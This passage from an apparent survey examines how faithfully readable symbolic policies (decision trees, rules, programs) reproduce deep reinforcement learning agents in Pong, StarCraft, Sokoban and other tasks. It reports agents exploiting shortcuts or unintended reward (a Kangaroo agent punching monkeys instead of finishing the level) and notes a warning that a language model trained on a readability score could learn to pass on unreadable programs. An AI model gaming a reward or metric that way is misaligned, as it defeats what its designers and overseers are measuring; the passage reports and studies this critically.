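If a critical state counts 20 times as much as a routine one, the weighted agreement is (891 + 20 × 60)/(900 + 20 × 100) = 72.1%. If it counts only five times as much, the agreement is 85.1%. A weighted figure is therefore hard to interpret without its weights. VIPER, for example, weights each state by the return lost by taking the worst possible action there.

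Another measure is how much value the surrogate's action loses compared with the network's. In the Pong state from the first section, the network moves down, and the values of down, stay and up are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. A surrogate that stays loses 0.3 and one that moves up loses 0.8, but each counts as one mismatch under plain agreement. The expert's critic can supply these values, as it does for Deproost and colleagues. The measure is reliable only if the critic's estimates are good, and it assumes that the expert chooses all later actions.

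An exact formula avoids that assumption. If the network always takes its most likely action a_N, then

return lost = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d_N(s) [Q_S(s, a_N) − V_S(s)]

Here d_N is the discounted visit frequency under the network, and Q_S and V_S are values under the surrogate. The bracketed term is the benefit of taking the network's action once and then following the surrogate. It is zero wherever the network and surrogate agree, so only disagreements contribute.

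Without these values, only a worst-case bound is available. For a disagreement rate ε and rewards of magnitude at most R, the loss is at most 2Rε/(1 − γ)². With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a disagreement rate of 1%, the bound is 200, which is the largest difference in return that any two policies could have. On the two-room task, Garrido-Merchán's refined bound was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. Removing one factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for a factor of 100. The rest is presumably because most disagreements reduce the return by far less than the worst case. However, the refined bound requires exact values for every state, which nobody can compute for an Atari game.

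Dahlin and colleagues compared values by experiment. They started both policies from the same m states, measured the returns V_N and V_S, and calculated

error = √[(1/m) Σₛ (V_N(s) − V_S(s))²] / max |V|

On mountain-car, with 400 starting states, this error barely changed with the depth of the tree. Action agreement predicted the trees' performance better.

### Probabilities and continuous actions

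Two policies can have the same most likely action and still behave differently if they choose at random. In the same Pong state, the network's probabilities for down, stay and up are 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. A surrogate with 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 counts as a match, although it stays still more than twice as often. Two common measures detect the difference:

TV = ½ Σₐ |π_N(a|s) − π_S(a|s)|

KL = Σₐ π_N(a|s) log[π_N(a|s) / π_S(a|s)]

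The total variation distance (TV) is 0.286 here, so the two policies would choose different actions 28.6% of the time even if their random draws were coordinated as well as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which equals the excess cross-entropy in INSIGHT's training loss, is 0.18. For a rule that always moves down in this state, TV is only 0.214 but KL is infinite, because the rule gives zero probability to actions that the network sometimes takes.

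Randomness also limits how well any surrogate can predict recorded actions. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which distils an agent built on a language model, runs the original agent again on the same information and counts how often it repeats its recorded choice. It then divides the surrogate's accuracy by this repeat rate, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the different actions so that common ones do not dominate. In this state, the Pong network would repeat its choice with probability 0.786² + 0.175² + 0.039² = 0.65. With plain accuracy, a rule that always moves down would therefore score 0.786/0.65 = 1.21. This rule never varies its action, so a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the surrogate has reproduced the network's behaviour.

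When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, exact matches almost never occur, so researchers usually measure the squared difference. *ORCAID* (2026) reports this error on test data separately from the ratio of returns and the size of the surrogate. But averaging this error over separate states ignores the order of the actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compared a tree with a TD3 network on a cart-pole task. On the same recorded states, the tree's forces followed the network's closely, but over time the network varied its force smoothly while the tree switched rapidly between a few levels.

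### Equal returns, different actions

In the 20 × 20 grid where Coppens and colleagues learned rules, the goal is in the top right corner. Suppose the agent starts in the bottom left. One policy goes right and then up, and another goes up and then right. Both reach the goal in 38 moves and earn the same return. But they agree in only 50% of the states along the first policy's path, because they choose different actions in the 19 states of the bottom row and the same action in the 19 states of the last column.

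If a deterministic surrogate matched a deterministic network in every state the network reaches, both would play the same episodes and earn the same return. Any real difference in return therefore proves that they disagree in at least one of those states, but its size does not measure how often they disagree.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, measured both on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They argue that methods such as VIPER pursue reward and model fidelity only indirectly. Their own method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return when the surrogate's action probabilities differ from the network's:

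score = return − η (π_N(a|s) − π_S(a|s))²

where η sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives averages over ten training runs. On the map called 3m the agent controls three marines, and on 8m it controls eight. Besides decision trees, FIPE was combined with two other kinds of surrogate: nearest neighbours, which copies the action from the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between the actions.

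| Surrogate | 3m: agreement | 3m: games won | 8m: agreement | 8m: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

On 8m, agreement is almost the same for all five surrogates, while the share of games won ranges from under 1% to 79%. VIPER's tree and the support vector machine differ by less than half a percentage point in agreement. They probably make their mistakes in different situations, and some mistakes lose the battle. On 3m, FIPE's tree agrees with the network far more often than VIPER's does. The penalty may be the reason, but FIPE also runs small contests between candidate surrogates and favours the winners, which could also explain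 the difference. Liu and colleagues also average agreement and normalized reward into a single score. This score is unhelpful for judging an explanation because a high reward can make up for poor agreement.

Two studies of Atari games and a lunar lander also found that a surrogate's agreement with the network did not reliably indicate how well it scored. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) fitted simple surrogates to states near the boundaries where a network's choice of action changes. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression (a linear model with softmax probabilities) chose the same action as a PPO network in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. In the racing game Road Runner, a tree matched a DQN in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly more than the network did.

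In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used all the states visited in 1,000 episodes instead of only boundary states. On the lunar lander, a tree agreed with a DQN in 78.0% of states and achieved 45.6% of the DQN's return. A logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states but achieved 198.4% of the return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is sensible for choosing a policy to replace the network, but agreement should come first when choosing one to explain it.

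The logistic regression leaves out some of the DQN's weaknesses, so someone who studied the regression would expect better landings than the DQN achieves. Stating the surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's can also exaggerate the difference. In Pong, if the network averages 1 and the surrogate averages 2, the surrogate's return is 200% of the network's, although they differ by only one point on a 42-point scale.

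Garrido-Merchán's method first extracts a program that describes the network, then turns it into a replacement by editing its rules and keeping only the edits that raise the return. In all fifteen runs on the two-room task, the edited programs beat the networks, whose training had been cut short. Part of this advantage could come from randomness, because the networks sampled their actions and the programs did not. On cart-pole, the extracted programs imitated the network well, but decision trees earned higher returns than the programs in all fifteen runs.

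A higher return can still reveal a weakness in the network. *ORCAID* takes rules from a surrogate, mirrors them (for example from left to right), and lets them override the network in the mirrored situations. If the return rises, the network was handling those situations badly. This comparison is useful as long as nobody mistakes the improved policy for the original one.

### When a study reports only return

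In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) present DeRAN, which distils neural networks that control mobile phone networks into formulas and rules. They tested it on a working indoor 5G network with 14 phones, in five runs of 10,000 decisions each. In one task the agent divides radio capacity among three types of service, and in the other it decides whether a phone should switch to another cell. DeRAN earned 78% of the neural network's reward in the first task and 87% in the second.

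DeRAN's training includes matching the network. Its formulas minimize the squared difference from the network's outputs, and its rules minimize the KL divergence. The published results give rewards, service quality and policy size, but not how closely the symbolic policy's actions agree with the network's. Counting matches would have been easy in the second task, where the only actions are to stay or to switch.

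The service results show why the rewards cannot replace that count. In the first task, phones missed their data-rate targets 3.6% of the time under DeRAN and 7.4% under the neural network. The improvement comes from a separate safety component, the action shield, which corrects actions that break known limits and replaces risky ones with past decisions that worked in similar conditions. Without the shield, phones missed their targets 17.6% of the time and the reward fell to 62% of the network's. The full system probably uses more radio capacity than the network to avoid shortfalls, since its reward is lower even though its service is better. An operator who wants to know what the network would have done needs to know how closely the formulas match it before the shield changes their output.

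### How agreement changes with size

A larger tree can represent more of the network's choices, but agreement does not always rise with size. On mountain-car, Dahlin and colleagues trained trees of depth two to nine on 167,085 recorded states. For ordinary trees, agreement on the grid rose with every extra level up to depth nine, which had 285 tests. Their return had reached the network's at depth seven, with 165 tests, so stopping there would have given a less accurate description of the network. Soft trees, which weigh all the inputs at every test, agreed best at depth five and less at greater depths, probably because the larger ones fitted accidental details of the recording. On cart-pole, agreement was about the same for ordinary trees of every depth, and three tests were enough for the maximum return.

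In a racing game played from pixels, trees needed a depth of 16 to match the network's actions almost perfectly on a single track, and a depth of 20 to match more than 99% of them on three tracks combined. These figures may partly reflect memorization. Every race began from the same position, and the researchers randomly assigned individual frames to training or testing. Ten races on each track gave 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 frames, all multiples of ten, as they would be if the ten races were identical. In that case, nearly every test frame also appeared in the training data.

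The more features the rules use, the more rules it can take to match the network closely. Garrido-Merchán analysed rules that divide each feature's range into B intervals. Disagreement with the network shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but a slanted boundary, such as one that depends on the difference between two heights, can require about B^(k−1) rules for k features. Halving the disagreement could therefore take about 2³ = 8 times as many rules with cart-pole's four features, and about 2⁵ = 32 times as many with six. As with the Pong rule, supplying the difference between the heights as a feature avoids this growth.

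Complexity also varies across states. In Deproost and colleagues' surrogate for the lunar lander, the small regions cluster around the height where the descent begins and around ground level, where the network's behaviour is probably least linear. Reducing the surrogate to a few pieces would therefore worsen the match most near the ground, where a mistake can crash the lander, and an average over all states could hide this.

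Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to three levels for readability, but they measured agreement and return with the full trees. The printed trees may agree with the networks much less often.

### What makes an agreement figure usable

Agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *ReShap*, a network trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man. A tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly, which Qian and colleagues rightly treat as uninformative. Similarly, if a network stays still 90% of the time, a rule that always stays still agrees with it 90% of the time, so a surrogate with 92% agreement has learned little. Reporting balanced accuracy, or the agreement for each action separately, shows this.

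The number of states tested limits how precisely agreement can be measured. If the 1,000 states in the earlier example were independent, the 95.1% would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the 60% in the 100 critical states would have a margin of about 10. Neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, so the true margins are wider. It is better to hold out whole episodes with varied starting positions for testing, and to calculate the uncertainty from the differences between episodes.

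The Atari surrogates in *ReShap* receive 16 unnamed features from a convolutional encoder, so their agreement with the network measures only how well they copy the steps after the encoder. Perception errors also affect a surrogate that uses object positions, so it should be tested with the positions its own perception module supplies. For agents with several units, such as the StarCraft marines, researchers also need to state whether a match means that one unit's action agrees or that all of them do. If each of eight marines matches independently 77% of the time, all eight match in 12% of states.

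A usable statement for the invented example might read: "In 1,000 states from 20 new episodes, where the network always took its most likely action, the 31-test tree printed below chose the same action 95.1% of the time. Always choosing the most common action would match the network 70% of the time. In the 100 states where a wrong action loses at least one point, the tree matched the network 60% of the time."

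## Does the symbolic policy act for the network's reasons?

A surrogate can match every action the network takes in ordinary play without capturing the network's reasons. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a network can learn to base its moves on the position of either one.

### Two rules that agree in ordinary play

The invented Pong rule from the first section compares the ball's height with the height of the agent's paddle. Suppose a second rule compares the height of the opponent's paddle with the height of the agent's paddle. Both rules keep the agent's paddle still if the difference is 0.05 or less. The states in this table are also invented.

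| Situation | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Own paddle | Ball rule | Opponent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 | down | down |
| Ordinary play | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 | up | up |
| Ordinary play | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | stay | stay |
| Opponent frozen | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.50 | down | up |
| Opponent hidden | 0.62 | recorded as 0 | 0.50 | down | up |

The first three states are not enough to determine which rule chose the actions, and adding more states like them would not help. This is an identification problem, because several explanations fit the data equally well. A third candidate is a network that steers by the average of the two heights. It would match both rules in ordinary play, but with the opponent frozen it would aim for 0.46 and stay still.

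Given such a recording, a tree-fitting algorithm picks whichever feature happens to separate the actions slightly better. If the researcher supplies only one of the two features, as Bastani and colleagues did for VIPER's Pong tree, the tree cannot use the other.

Only states in which the ball and the opponent no longer move together can distinguish the rules. Freezing the opponent is a cleaner test than hiding it, because the effect of hiding it depends on what the policy receives for a missing object. The table uses an assumed height of 0, so the second rule sends its paddle to the top of the screen. If the perception step repeated the last known height instead, the paddle would go somewhere else.

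### SCoBots and the opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained Pong agents rely on the opponent. They used SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which choose an action in three stages. An object extractor lists the objects with properties such as position, size and colour. A relation extractor then applies functions that people chose in advance, such as the distance between two objects along one axis. Finally, an action selector picks the action. The selector is first trained as a small neural network with PPO, then VIPER converts it into a decision tree that plays the game. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied the objects and each agent trained on 20 million frames.

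The tree's decision path for one Pong state tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then examined the opponent's movements and found that its paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. If the ball's heights are spread evenly over the screen, the opponent's paddle predicts them with a typical error of about 2.6% of the screen, half the margin in the invented rules. The ball also flickers, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this makes the paddle the more reliable cue.

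To confirm this reliance, they tested agents trained on the ordinary game on altered versions, including one where the opponent plays but is invisible and one where it stops moving after returning the ball. With the opponent invisible, both the SCoBots and ordinary convolutional networks fell to about the level of random play. Heat maps of the convolutional networks had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as would be expected from sensible play.

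VIPER had extracted the tree from the SCoBots agent's own selector, so the tree was not a surrogate for those convolutional networks. It did supply a hypothesis about them, and hiding the opponent tested that hypothesis on them directly. A readable policy can be a useful source of hypotheses about a network even if it matches the network poorly.

To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could then play whether or not the opponent was visible. The table gives average scores over three training runs. For the guided agents, they removed objects, relations or actions that they considered unimportant, and in Kangaroo and Skiing they also added a reward.

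| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The ordinary Pong scores barely differ, so they could not have revealed which agents depended on the opponent. In Kangaroo, the tree of an unguided agent showed a different fault, which was that the agent stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys because this earns more than climbing to the captive joey. The guided agents, which were rewarded for moving towards the joey, completed the level. Guidance did not always raise the score, and in Boxing the score fell by 28 points. The convolutional networks were also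 weak in some games. In a version of Kangaroo without randomly repeated actions, the same kind of network scored 13,297.

This repair depends on retraining. Removing the opponent only from a surrogate's inputs would leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

### Tests on simplified games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to other games. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 altered versions of Atari games, most easier than the originals. The agents trained only on the originals. The table shows Pong scores when the opponent freezes after returning the ball. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results.

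| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO, binary masks | 19 | 12 |

C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an algorithm for training on many machines at once. The last two agents see images with the background masked out. One of them and the plain PPO network both score 18 in ordinary Pong, but their scores differ by 27 points once the opponent freezes. Networks with the same score can evidently play for different reasons, so an explanation of one Pong network may not hold for another. The text INSIGHT generated for Pong, covered in a later section, also suggests reliance on the opponent.

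In a comparison on 15 games, about 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Human scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, stopping all the cars raised the average human score from 18 to 36. The PPO network's score fell from 31 to 8, although IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35.

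A drop in score does not always indicate a shortcut. In Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, the PPO network's score fell from 13,525 to 0. An agent that earns its points by punching monkeys would lose them in this version even if it perceived the scene perfectly. The drop reveals a goal that the game's designers did not intend, which is a different fault from relying on the wrong object to decide how to move. Altered pictures can also disrupt a network because they are unfamiliar. The frozen opponent in Pong is better evidence of a shortcut, because the ball still arrives as before and the player can still score by returning it.

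Agents that receive object lists barely react to colour changes, because these don't alter their useful inputs. SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 games, but most gameplay changes still hurt every kind of object-based agent, so a readable policy can also rely on shortcuts.

Researchers could test a surrogate by measuring how often it chooses the same action as the network in the states after the opponent freezes. A faithful surrogate of the DQN in the table should make the same bad moves there. Blüml and colleagues measured how well agents play, so their results do not show whether any surrogate would pass this test.

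### Does the network use the features that the tree uses?

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, tested a surrogate's reasons on the network itself. The network was a Rainbow agent, an improved DQN, trained for a million steps on each of 13 games. Their perception step groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into sprites and records each sprite's position and velocity. The surrogate, a decision tree, then learned to predict the agent's actions. In new episodes that began with a different number of idle steps, the tree predicted the action correctly in 90.0% of states in Pong, 99.9% in Kung Fu Master and 58.0% in Boxing.

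They knew that a tree could get the right answer for the wrong reason, so they altered the features it considered important and watched the agent. For this test they replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees, and the procedure had four steps:

1. Rank the sprites by Shapley value, which measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and select the top 10%.
2. Search three levels of tests in each of the 100 trees, which gives eight groups of recorded states per tree, and draw one state from each group.
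3. Copy the selected sprites' values from each drawn state into the original one. This gives 800 altered states.
4. Keep the altered state that most reduces the ensemble's confidence in its original prediction, and show it to the agent.

The agent had no part in choosing the alterations, but it changed its action in 72% of cases on average. The rate was lowest in Asterix (40.6%) and highest in Ms. Pac-Man (94.6%), with Pong at 92.8%. Sieusahai and Guzdial take this as a sign that the surrogate and the agent make decisions in similar ways.

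The lack of a control weakens this result. The experiment did not swap the sprites that were unimportant to the surrogate, so any equally large disturbance might have changed the action as often. Pong has six actions, and an agent that picked one at random after the swap would differ from its original choice 83% of the time. Some of these actions also move the paddle in the same way, so a changed action may not change the movement. In Boxing, the agent changed its action in 86% of cases, although the surrogate predicted its ordinary actions poorly. The surrogate may have found the right features despite its errors, but we would also expect this result if large disturbances usually change the action.

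The test also counts any change in the agent's action as a success. If the ensemble predicts that a swap will switch the action from down to up, and the agent instead stays still, the test counts a success even though the prediction was wrong. A stricter test would check whether the agent switches to the predicted action, and would compare the effect of moving important sprites with that of moving unimportant ones the same distance. This comparison could also reveal reasons that the surrogate has missed. In Pong, for example, the agent might react strongly to the opponent's paddle even though the surrogate does not use it.

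### Plans inside a network

The tests described so far change what a network sees. Researchers can also look inside the network for its reasons, and the most detailed such work on game-playing agents concerns Sokoban. In this puzzle the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents are deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) networks, which nobody programmed to plan ahead. They have three memory layers laid out like the board, and they repeat their calculation three times before each move.

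Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. For every square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Probes that read the agent's memory did far better than probes that read the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate during the wait.

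A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the memory in levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels that tested where it walked and 80.6% of levels that tested where it pushed a box. Random edits of similar size, a kind of control that the Atari experiment lacked, succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%.

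In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan without probes in a separately trained DRC network. Its three memory layers have 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number per square. Of the 96 channels, 59 mark the future paths of the agent or the boxes. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the reduction was still 41.3%.

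Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out part of how the plan forms. Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles put negative values into the channels, and these values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. A correct account of a mechanism should make it possible to predict the effects of changes like this one.

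A memoryless decision tree would miss most of this because it chooses an action from the current board alone. If someone edits the agent's memory, the agent changes its route but the tree's output stays the same. The two can also differ without any editing. Taufeeque and colleagues describe earlier work which found that DRC agents often pause for a few steps before acting, and that their plans change faster during the pause. A deterministic tree that copied the pause would stay paused forever, because the board would never change, and one that skipped it would disagree with the agent at every step the agent waited.

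Even where the tree chose the right action, its explanation would be incomplete. Its rule might be to push a box right if the next square is free, when the agent is actually pushing the box along a route to a target ten squares away. One remedy would be to decode the planned direction for each square and add it to the structured state, so that rules could refer to the plan.

These findings may not apply to other agents. Sokoban takes place on a grid, and the DRC memory has the same layout, which makes a plan unusually easy to read. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a small version of Pac-Man and in a network without the DRC design, but left open whether a typical agent learns to plan in a typical environment. Even in the best-studied network, 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

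### Must a simplified explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design interpretable models for areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, rather than rely on explanations of opaque ones. Part of the case against explanations is that a simplified one must be wrong for some inputs, because a simple model that matched the network's output on every input could replace the network.

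This objection is harder to dismiss in Pong, where a surrogate that moves the paddle based on the ball could be wrong about the network's reasons in every state, even when it predicts the network's action correctly.

A defender of surrogates can answer that a partial account need not be false. The statement "While the opponent is following the ball, this network moves its paddle towards the ball's height" may be true in nearly every state it covers, though it doesn't cover states where the opponent is frozen. This answer works if the explanation specifies the conditions under which it holds and the reader can tell whether the present situation meets them. But it is hard to know which conditions to specify. Before SCoBots, someone describing a Pong network would probably not have mentioned the opponent's movement, because they had no reason to think it mattered.

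Replacing the network with a readable policy also does not help an investigator find out why the old network caused an accident.

For future decisions, a policy that is readable by design avoids the problem because it needs no second model to explain it. When a SCoBots tree plays Pong, the tests on its decision path select the move. These tests may be bad, as they were in the unguided tree, but the reader sees the ones the policy actually uses. Rudin goes further and proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that opaque models would rarely if ever qualify under such a rule. The proof would be hard to give because it has to cover every possible interpretable model.

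A fully readable policy can become too long to read when it has to choose every small movement. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses rules only for the larger choices. Its system, NEXUS, has several neural skills, such as shooting enemies in Seaquest, and a short program that picks among them. In the symbolic version, the program's conditions never overlap, so a reader can trace each choice of skill to exactly one rule. In a mixed version, several conditions can hold at once, and a neural network chooses among the skills they allow. Emunds and colleagues report that NEXUS agents cope better with simplified games than ordinary deep networks do. A rule can explain why the submarine is heading for the surface, but not why it turns left on the way up, because a neural skill chooses that movement.

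### What remains opaque in the perception network

SCoBots and NEXUS got their objects from the game in these experiments. If a perception network has to find the objects in pixels, concept leakage can bring the Pong problem back during perception. The network might estimate the height of a flickering ball partly from the opponent's paddle. Removing the opponent from the object list would not fix this, because the opponent would still be in the pixels. The agent would start to miss the ball as soon as the opponent froze.

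Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect perception by randomly leaving out 5% of the objects and shifting positions, typically by three pixels. Versions of SCoBots with a neural action selector learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo. But the errors did not depend on the rest of the scene, so the test does not cover leakage.

Researchers could check for this by freezing the opponent and comparing the predicted ball height with the true height in the game's memory. If the prediction drifts towards the opponent's paddle, "ball height" is the wrong name for that number. This check covers only the changes researchers think to try, and it does not explain how the network finds the ball. INSIGHT's perception module outputs a plain list of coordinates, without the board-like layout that made plans in Sokoban networks easy to find.

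## Can people read, verify and edit the extracted policies?

People can read a symbolic policy to predict what the agent will do, prove statements about the policy and edit it by hand, which they cannot do with a network's weights. How well this works depends on the policy's length and on what its conditions mean.

### Counting rules and conditions

Researchers usually measure readability by counting the rules in a policy, the conditions in those rules, or the length of the decision path, which is the number of conditions a reader has to check to work out one action. The invented Pong rule from the first section has two conditions. The reader checks one when the paddle should move down and both in the other two cases. If the three outcomes are equally common, the average path has 1.67 conditions.

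Counts do not show whether a condition makes sense. Emunds and colleagues reprint a Pong tree from SCoBots in which one test subtracts the ball's horizontal position from the height of the agent's paddle and compares the result with −1.20. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to say what the test checks for. Another test leads to "right" whether it passes or fails, so it lengthens the tree without affecting play. They also reprint INSIGHT's equation for Pong, where the score for a single action is a sum of more than 20 terms.

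A policy that copies its expert perfectly can still have odd conditions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* includes a program copied from a human expert's schedule for fertilizing maize in a simulator. The expert applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program always chose the same amounts, but it subtracts the number of days from the amount of nitrogen and compares the result with numbers such as −39.5, so someone who saw only the program would struggle to recover the schedule.

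In the same paper's user study, nineteen machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from INTERPRETER, INSIGHT, SCoBots and NUDGE. They judged how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether the agent chose the right action for the right reasons. INTERPRETER had the highest ratings on all three. But these ratings measure how well people feel they understand a policy. A stricter study would ask them to predict the agent's next action or find a fault that the researchers had planted.

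### Timing a policy written as plain code

User studies are slow and expensive, and counts can't be used to compare a tree with an equation, so Kohler and colleagues used the two measures described in the first section, size in bytes and computing time. They took networks trained on simple control tasks, simulated robots and four Atari games, and fitted about 40,000 smaller policies to them using behaviour cloning, DAgger and VIPER's weighting. The smaller policies were linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (which test combinations of features) and small neural networks. The trees had 4 to 128 nodes.

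Written out as plain Python, a linear policy for MountainCar computes three scores from the position x and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

```
push left:   0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
no push:    −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
push right: −0.763x +  8.237v + 0.054
```

At x = −0.5 and v = 0, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the car pushes right. A person needs six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons to work this out. A decision tree three levels deep needs at most three comparisons and no arithmetic.

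Writing the policies out matters because ordinary software libraries run many operations at once. Without this step, policies of the same class took almost the same time to run whatever their size, although user studies have found that a tree's size affects how well people understand it. INTERPRETER's trees also ran faster as plain Python programs, taking 79 microseconds per action compared with 236 in a standard library.

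Once written out, trees ran faster than neural networks, which agrees with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. But a neural network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which supports Lipton's point that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

The agreement with user studies is fairly loose. Kohler and colleagues tested no new users, and the studies they cite are about classifiers, which make one prediction at a time, rather than agents. A processor multiplies numbers about as fast as it compares them, but a person working by hand multiplies more slowly. Computing time therefore probably understates how much harder equations are for people.

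No policy class gave the best trade-off between readability and reward on every task. A small neural network did best on the lunar lander, and a tree did best on Pong. None of the policies reached the target score in Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict how long a good policy takes per action, the number of state variables was by far the most useful input. Choosing a tree does not guarantee a readable policy, and a large state makes readable policies hard to find in any class.

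### Rebuilding a program from its description

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replaced the human reader with language models. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model receives a program and describes it in everyday English, without going through it line by line.
2. A second model checks the description for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first model writes a new description.
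3. A third model receives only the description and the rules of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. It makes five attempts.
4. The researchers compare the behaviour of each rebuilt program with the original's and keep the best result.

All the models were GPT-4. The main experiment used 20 programs that a search algorithm had written for MicroRTS, a small strategy game. To make the programs harder to read, the researchers added 10 or 23 lines of code that did nothing. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original and how often it got the same result (win, draw or loss) against ten opponents. For comparison, the last row uses a different program picked at random from the 20.

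| Program given to the model | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| With 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| None, random program instead | 73.3% | 61.5% |

With 23 useless lines, the description was no better than a random guess from the same set. The 73% agreement on actions looks good only because workers spend much of any MicroRTS game collecting resources. Useless code had a smaller effect on ten programs written by people, for which agreement on actions fell from 98% to 85%.

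If a rebuilt program behaves like the original, that is good evidence that the description contained the important information. It is weaker evidence that a person would understand the program, because a language model may know the game better than a beginner. A newer model would probably ignore useless code more easily than GPT-4 did, so scores from different models are not comparable. Bashir and colleagues warn against training systems to maximize the score, because the first model could then learn to pass on the program in a form people cannot read.

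### Rules that choose among neural skills

Rules can be much shorter if they leave the detailed movements to something else. In NEXUS, introduced in the previous section, readable rules choose which neural skill controls the agent. For Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues use these rules, rewritten here in plain notation:

```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board:  surface
else if an enemy is near:                     fight
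else if a diver is available:                 rescue
otherwise:                                    fight
```

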